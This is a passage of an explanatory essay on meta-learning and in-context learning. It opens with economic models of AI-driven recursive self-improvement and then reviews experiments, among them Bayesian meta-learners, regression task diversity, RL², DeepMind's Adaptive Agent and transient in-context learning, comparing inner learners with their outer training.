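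The figures describe who does the work but don't measure how much faster it goes. They also come from Anthropic itself, though *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In their model, *algorithmic efficiency* accumulates, which means that training a model to a given level takes less and less computing power. They estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Developers keep their knowledge of how to train efficiently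 even when they discard every weight of an old model, so starting each model from scratch loses much less than it seems to.

Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI systems that can help find it. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

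ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

Here ε₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of improvement, ε₂ is their effect on AI capabilities, and ε₃ is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of improvement.

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 0.8. Each advance speeds up research too little to sustain the growth rate, so progress gradually slows unless companies add people or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, ε₃ would rise to 1.2 and the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate by itself. A fairly ordinary improvement can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. The elasticities can also fall if research runs short of something AI can't replace, such as computing power for experiments.

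The researchers applied the model to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that AI research would accelerate by itself only if each additional point made it at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so it probably isn't doing so yet, although they find ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

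The 9 percent depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI has automated all of it, so the absence of level 5 work at Anthropic is not very reassuring on its own. But full automation would not guarantee runaway acceleration, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

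## How far trained inner learners have gone beyond their outer training

Company figures on AI research mix the work of people, models and computers, so we can't use them to measure how quickly a trained network learns by itself. Small experiments are better for this because researchers choose everything the outer optimizer trains on, freeze the weights, and then give the network something new.

Suppose a network has trained on a huge number of linear rules, each of which multiplies two inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. It then receives two examples of a rule that wasn't in its training, in which (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −1. For the input (2, 5), it outputs 1, because 2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 1.

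The network needed only two examples to learn the new rule, whereas the outer optimizer needed a vast number of steps before the network could do this at all. But the two examples also fit a different rule, which is to multiply the first input by 3, subtract the second, and add the product of the two inputs. That rule gives 11 for (2, 5). The network answers 1 because every rule in its training was linear. It got that assumption from the outer optimizer and only the numbers 3 and −1 from the examples.

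A programmer could have supplied the assumption instead. Gradient descent on a model with two weights, both starting at 0, can learn the same rule from the same two examples. If each step halves the remaining error, both weights will be within 0.003 of the right values after ten steps, with no earlier training. So the network's speed comes from having few possibilities left to choose between, and doesn't require a better way of adjusting numbers.

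Learning faster is therefore separate from getting further. A network learns faster if it needs less time or data for each new task, and it gets further if it can eventually do something that its outer training had not already prepared it to do. Of the four senses of "outpace", speed and data efficiency concern learning faster, while final performance and total contribution depend on how far the learner gets.

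### The best possible guesser

There is a theoretical limit on how far such a learner can get. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that a network trained across many tasks approaches the best possible guesser for those tasks. This guesser is *Bayesian*, meaning it starts with a probability for each task it might face, raises the probability of tasks that fit what it has seen, and averages the predictions for each task, weighted by these probabilities.

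Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. For each training sequence, a program draws a coin and flips it repeatedly, and the network predicts every flip. The best prediction for the first flip is 50 percent heads. If the first flip is heads, there is an 80 percent chance that the coin is the first kind, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. After two heads it is 76 percent.

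Nobody has to program this calculation. Of all the training sequences that begin with heads, 68 percent continue with heads, so gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the network's output towards 68 percent. Ortega and colleagues describe the result as *amortized* learning, meaning that the training run does the difficult computation once and the network then gets nearly the right answer with little computation each time. They add that training can take a great deal of computation.

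If the trained network is then given a coin that always lands heads, its prediction will rise towards 80 percent and stay there, even after a thousand heads in a row, because no coin in the bag landed heads more often than that. The network learns only by working out which familiar coin it has. If the same is true of trained inner learners in general, they can learn very fast and still struggle with anything really new, as Lehman and colleagues feared.

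How restrictive this is depends on the training tasks. If the bag had contained coins of every possible bias in equal proportions, the best guess after ten heads would be 11/12, or about 92 percent, and would keep rising towards 100 with more heads. Ortega and colleagues also describe a bag that contains every computer program, with short programs more likely than long ones. The best guesser for that bag could learn any pattern a program can produce. "Only identifying the task" can therefore mean anything from telling two coins apart to something like scientific discovery, although no real training run covers every program.

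Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 small tasks. Ten involved predicting the next observation. The other four were *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses between levers with unknown payouts and has to balance trying other levers against pulling the one that has paid best so far. The researchers picked these tasks because they could calculate the ideal strategy for each and compare the trained networks with it.

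The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal strategies, and training runs that started out differently ended with the same behavior. The networks' internal states could also largely stand in for the ideal guesser's records. The match was imperfect, perhaps because a network stores unnecessary details. For a coin, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, but a network may distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads.

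These tasks lasted 20 steps each and came from the same distribution in training and testing. The experiment therefore tests how efficiently the networks learn from data within the training range, and they did about as well as possible. Mikulik and colleagues caution that results may differ on more complex tasks, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal strategy, or training may not find it. A real learner may therefore perform well below the theoretical limit.

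Reaching the ceiling also doesn't make a learner cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that Bayesian agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to be wary when they lack knowledge. After a thousand heads, the coin network would still output 80 percent, with no sign that anything was wrong. Correcting this weakness requires changing the outer training. The paper proposes changes that made agents respond to missing knowledge in simple decision experiments.

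### Beyond the list of training tasks

Real training data always contains a limited set of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network can learn tasks outside that set. Their tasks were linear rules with eight inputs and slightly noisy outputs. For each experiment, they drew the coefficients of M rules from a bell curve and trained the network only on those rules. Then they tested it on new rules drawn the same way, giving it up to 16 examples of each.

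They compared the network with two ideal guessers. One knows the exact list. It gives each listed rule a weight that depends on how well the rule fits the examples, then averages the rules. The other treats every rule from the bell curve as possible. Its method is *ridge regression*, which fits a linear rule while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and w is the estimated rule.

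The example with two inputs shows how much the guessers can differ. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression divides both coefficients by 1.25 to get 2.4 and −0.8, so its answer for (2, 5) is 0.8. If the list contains only two rules, one with coefficients 2 and 0 and the other with −1 and 4, the first fits the examples far better. The list guesser therefore gives that rule nearly all the weight, and its answer is about 4. More examples won't help, because the correct rule isn't on the list.

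With lists of up to about 64 rules, the network became the list guesser, as one would expect when training rewards good predictions on the listed rules. It performed poorly on new rules. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same list changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training brought the network closer to the list guesser below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, where the network learned new rules about as well as ridge regression does.

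This happened even though the list guesser would have achieved a lower training loss. The list guesser also remained much worse than ridge regression on new rules, which shows that the list was still too short to cover the possible rules well. The network might instead have blurred the rules together because it couldn't memorise so many precisely. To check this, the researchers blurred the list guesser's rules by whatever amount gave the best results on new rules. At moderate list lengths, the network still did better than the blurred list guesser.

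The threshold rose only modestly for harder problems, to roughly 32,768 rules with 16 inputs and 65,536 with 32. It was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat. These results fit Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that limited capacity favours general methods over long lists of responses.

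The experiment tests data efficiency and, to a limited extent, final performance. The network did better on new rules than the ideal guesser for its training list, so it went beyond the list. But the new rules were all linear and came from the same bell curve as the training rules, so the paper's phrase "fundamentally new tasks" somewhat overstates the result. The network matched the best guesser for that bell curve but did not exceed it. It also reached the general method during training, so gradient descent made the important generalization, and the inner learner then applied it to each new rule.

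The threshold for language models is hard to estimate because nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into separate tasks. Raventós and colleagues think their result may mean that models can learn many language tasks that differ a lot from their training text. They also found that, below the threshold, training on more data without more variety made models worse at learning new rules. The number of training tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn.

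### Networks that learn by trial and error

The rules in these examples come with correct answers, but an agent often has to find out for itself what works. In 2016, two groups trained networks to do this. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) developed *RL²* because reinforcement learning was slow. The algorithms of the time needed almost 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, compared with two hours for a human player. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) had much the same aim in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

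Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Training works as follows:

1. A program draws a new task, such as a set of levers with new payouts, and clears the network's internal state.
2. The network plays the task for a while. It receives its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs, so its internal state can record what has worked.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights to increase the total reward across all the steps of a task, and the process repeats with new tasks.

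Nobody tells the network to explore, but its score covers the whole task, so trying an unknown lever early can raise the total even if it lowers the score at first. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore as fast as possible. Training produced this inner learning method, whereas programmers wrote MAML's.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 problems, each with two levers and 100 pulls. They then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new problems. It lost less reward to bad choices than two well-known algorithms people had designed for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, the ideal strategy here. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, so it was learning from its rewards.

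In another version, the two levers' chances of paying always added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave information about both. A network trained on these problems can use this connection, which standard algorithms do not, and that is the main advantage of learning a learning method from data. The researchers also tested networks on lever odds slightly outside the training range, and the skill partly carried over.

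Duan and colleagues used more levers and more pulls. These are the average total rewards on 1,000 new problems:

| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network's small leads in the first two rows don't exceed the theoretical optimum, because the Gittins index is optimal for an endless series of pulls in which later rewards count for less, and the researchers had to approximate it. To find out why the network fell behind in the last row, they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found, which means the outer optimizer was limiting the inner learner's performance.

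The same researchers also trained a network to find its way through mazes using only visual input. It trained on 1,000 five-by-five mazes, with two attempts at each. In new mazes of that size, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was using what it had learned about the target's location. In nine-by-nine mazes, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8.

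The large mazes were bigger than any used in training, but the task was otherwise the same. The network also learned less reliably in them. Its second route was no longer than its first in 71.4 percent of large mazes, compared with 91.7 percent of small ones. When the researchers allowed up to five attempts, the network did not improve after the second. In small mazes, its third, fourth and fifth routes took 42 to 44 steps, slightly more than its second. Training had never rewarded it for improving after a second attempt. These numbers come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs.

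### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Levers and small mazes are very simple worlds. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic method on a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task might require the agent to make a particular object by bringing two others together. If it chooses the wrong pair, both may disappear. The rules for combining objects are often hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

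Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier trials. It trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six trials per task. The program chose tasks near the limit of what the agent could do, because most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to learn from.

The researchers then tested the agent, with its weights frozen, on 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on. More trials improved its score on over 80 percent of them. In a typical task with hidden rules, it tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then repeated it more efficiently. On 30 further hand-designed tasks, it improved at least as steeply as human players, especially in the first few trials. However, the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

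Its outer training took far longer than a human player's practice. It consisted of 100 billion steps, and the agent takes 7.5 steps per second of simulated time, so this comes to about 420 years of continuous play. Thirteen trials, the most in the main tests, take less than nine minutes. The earlier experiments show a similar imbalance:

| Learner | Outer training | Learning on one new task |
|---|---|---|
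| Linear rules, Raventós and colleagues | About 2 billion examples | Up to 16 examples |
| Two levers, Wang and colleagues | 2 million pulls | 100 pulls |
| Up to 50 levers, Duan and colleagues | Up to 250 million pulls, if the batch size counts pulls | Up to 500 pulls |
| Adaptive Agent, Bauer and colleagues | 100 billion steps | Up to 3,900 steps |

All four inner learners learn far faster, and from far less data, than the process that trained them. But the outer training prepared each network for a whole family of tasks, so comparing all of that training with learning a single task is misleading. Suppose an agent starting from nothing needed 10 million steps to master one XLand task. The Adaptive Agent's training would then have taken as many steps as learning 10,000 tasks separately. Beyond roughly that number of tasks, the Adaptive Agent would need fewer steps in total, because each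 new task takes it very few.

The researchers also compared the inner learner with further outer training, which is rarely done. They *fine-tuned* a copy of the agent by continuing to train its weights on the test tasks. On one task with hidden rules, the ordinary agent learned for a few minutes with its weights fixed, and its score after eight trials came close to the fine-tuned copy's but did not exceed it.

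The agent failed where its training had gaps. One hand-designed task, which people could solve but the agent could not, requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. The tests also used the same world and the same kinds of objects and rules as training, so the tasks were new but within a familiar range. These results are what one would expect if the agent's inner learning were close to the Bayesian ceiling or below it.

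As with the mazes, the outer training determined how long the agent went on learning. When trained with up to six trials per task, it stopped improving after about 13. When the researchers trained it with up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes. A longer memory alone made no difference, because the agent had never learned to use it.

The ordinary agent showed one small sign of learning beyond what its training had prepared it for. The researchers let a fine-tuned agent control the first trial while the ordinary agent only observed. The ordinary agent then did better than it would have without the demonstration, although its training had never included anything like this. It didn't match the demonstrator, and demonstrations by people could not make up for what was missing from the training tasks.

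More varied training extended what the agent could learn. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for larger networks. This is consistent with the regression experiments, where variety mattered more than the amount of data. But it also means that these inner learners improved because researchers improved the outer training, not because any of them widened its own range.

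### Inner learning that appears and fades

The researchers in these experiments set out to produce learners, but Ortega and colleagues argue that inner learning can also arise without anyone planning it. A network with limited memory has only so many possible memory states, so if it predicts a single endless stream of data, it must keep returning to some of them. The stream may continue differently after each return to a given state, so the stretches between returns act like separate tasks. Training on the stream can then teach the network to work out which kind of stretch it is in. They say the drawback is that developers can't easily control what the network learns to learn.

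An inner learner can also disappear with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on artificial data that the networks could predict correctly either by using the examples in their context or by storing the answers in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, but as training continued and the training loss kept falling, it faded and the networks relied on stored answers instead. This happened in networks of various sizes and with several datasets.

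Suppose that a symbol has the label 7 throughout training, and that the context usually includes a labelled copy of it. If someone later changes the label in the context to 4, a network that reads the label from its context will still be right, while one that has memorised the label will go on answering 7. Training with a fixed label does not test for this difference, and the loss favours whichever method gives slightly better predictions.

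Raventós and colleagues saw something similar with lists below their threshold. The network first moved towards ridge regression, then turned back towards the list guesser. Longer lists delayed the turn, with four times as many rules roughly doubling the delay. Above the threshold, the network kept moving towards ridge regression, even when the researchers trained it for four times as long. The fading therefore seems to depend on whether the network can do better by memorising its tasks.

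This finding weakens any claim that large-scale training must produce ever stronger inner learners. It also supports Byrnes's worry that training may store biology in a network without teaching the network to learn from textbooks. The effect should be much smaller where every task is new, as with random mazes or an invented language, because there is no fixed answer to store. Language models train on both kinds of material. The finding concerns whether inner learning survives and doesn't measure how fast or how far a surviving learner can go.

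### Selection as the outer optimizer

The outer optimizer in all these experiments was gradient descent. A recent simulation used selection instead, with gradient descent as the inner learner. In each generation, every network trained on a task, and the program then scored it. The best networks became parents, and their children inherited the parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. What a network learned could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but its offspring did not inherit what it had learned, much as in animals.

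One task was to match items, such as plants and animals, with their attributes. Networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training to learn it, while networks from generation 4,000 needed only 148. Selection had sped up learning without making the networks better at the task before training. The compressed genomes of Shuvaev and colleagues had the opposite effect on photographs, improving performance before training but not the speed of learning.

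The result supports the idea that selection can produce a learner that learns faster than selection does. It measures speed only on the task the networks had evolved for, so it doesn't show that they would learn anything else quickly. The evolved networks also didn't reach a higher standard, because all the networks trained until they reached the same one. The benefit didn't appear in a second task, balancing a pole. After 2,000 generations, the networks were about as bad as untrained ones, and both dropped the pole after about six steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent or ordinary selection kept it up for the full 1,000 steps.

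### The same facts in context or in weights

A fairer comparison gives the inner learner and the outer optimizer the same information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) does this with pretrained language models, using new datasets whose contents the models could not have learned in pretraining. In one condition, a model receives the information in its context, and in the other, gradient descent trains the information into its weights. Both models then answer questions that require them to go beyond the exact statements they received.

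For example, one document might state that all glons are vokes, another that all vokes are blue, and the test question might be what colour glons are. A model with both documents in its context can combine them when it answers. Fine-tuning on the documents may only make each sentence more probable, without storing the conclusion that glons are blue.

The paper reports that fine-tuning can generalize surprisingly narrowly, and that learning in context can sometimes generalize better. This is a direct test of data efficiency, because both methods receive the same facts and the inner learner sometimes gets more out of them. It is a limited test of final performance, because the facts were new to the models but the kinds of reasoning needed to combine them were probably common in their training text.

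The advantage appears only in some cases, and the information has to fit into the context. Fine-tuning on a small dataset also involves much less training than pretraining, which presumably taught the models how to combine facts. The result still counts against the view that learning with fixed weights is always a weaker version of training, but it doesn't show that in-context learning could replace the outer optimizer.

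The outer optimizer can also benefit from what the inner learner infers. The paper proposes adding a model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data. In the invented example, the model would first read both documents and write that glons are blue, and training would then include that sentence. This method improved generalization on several of the paper's tests and on other benchmarks.
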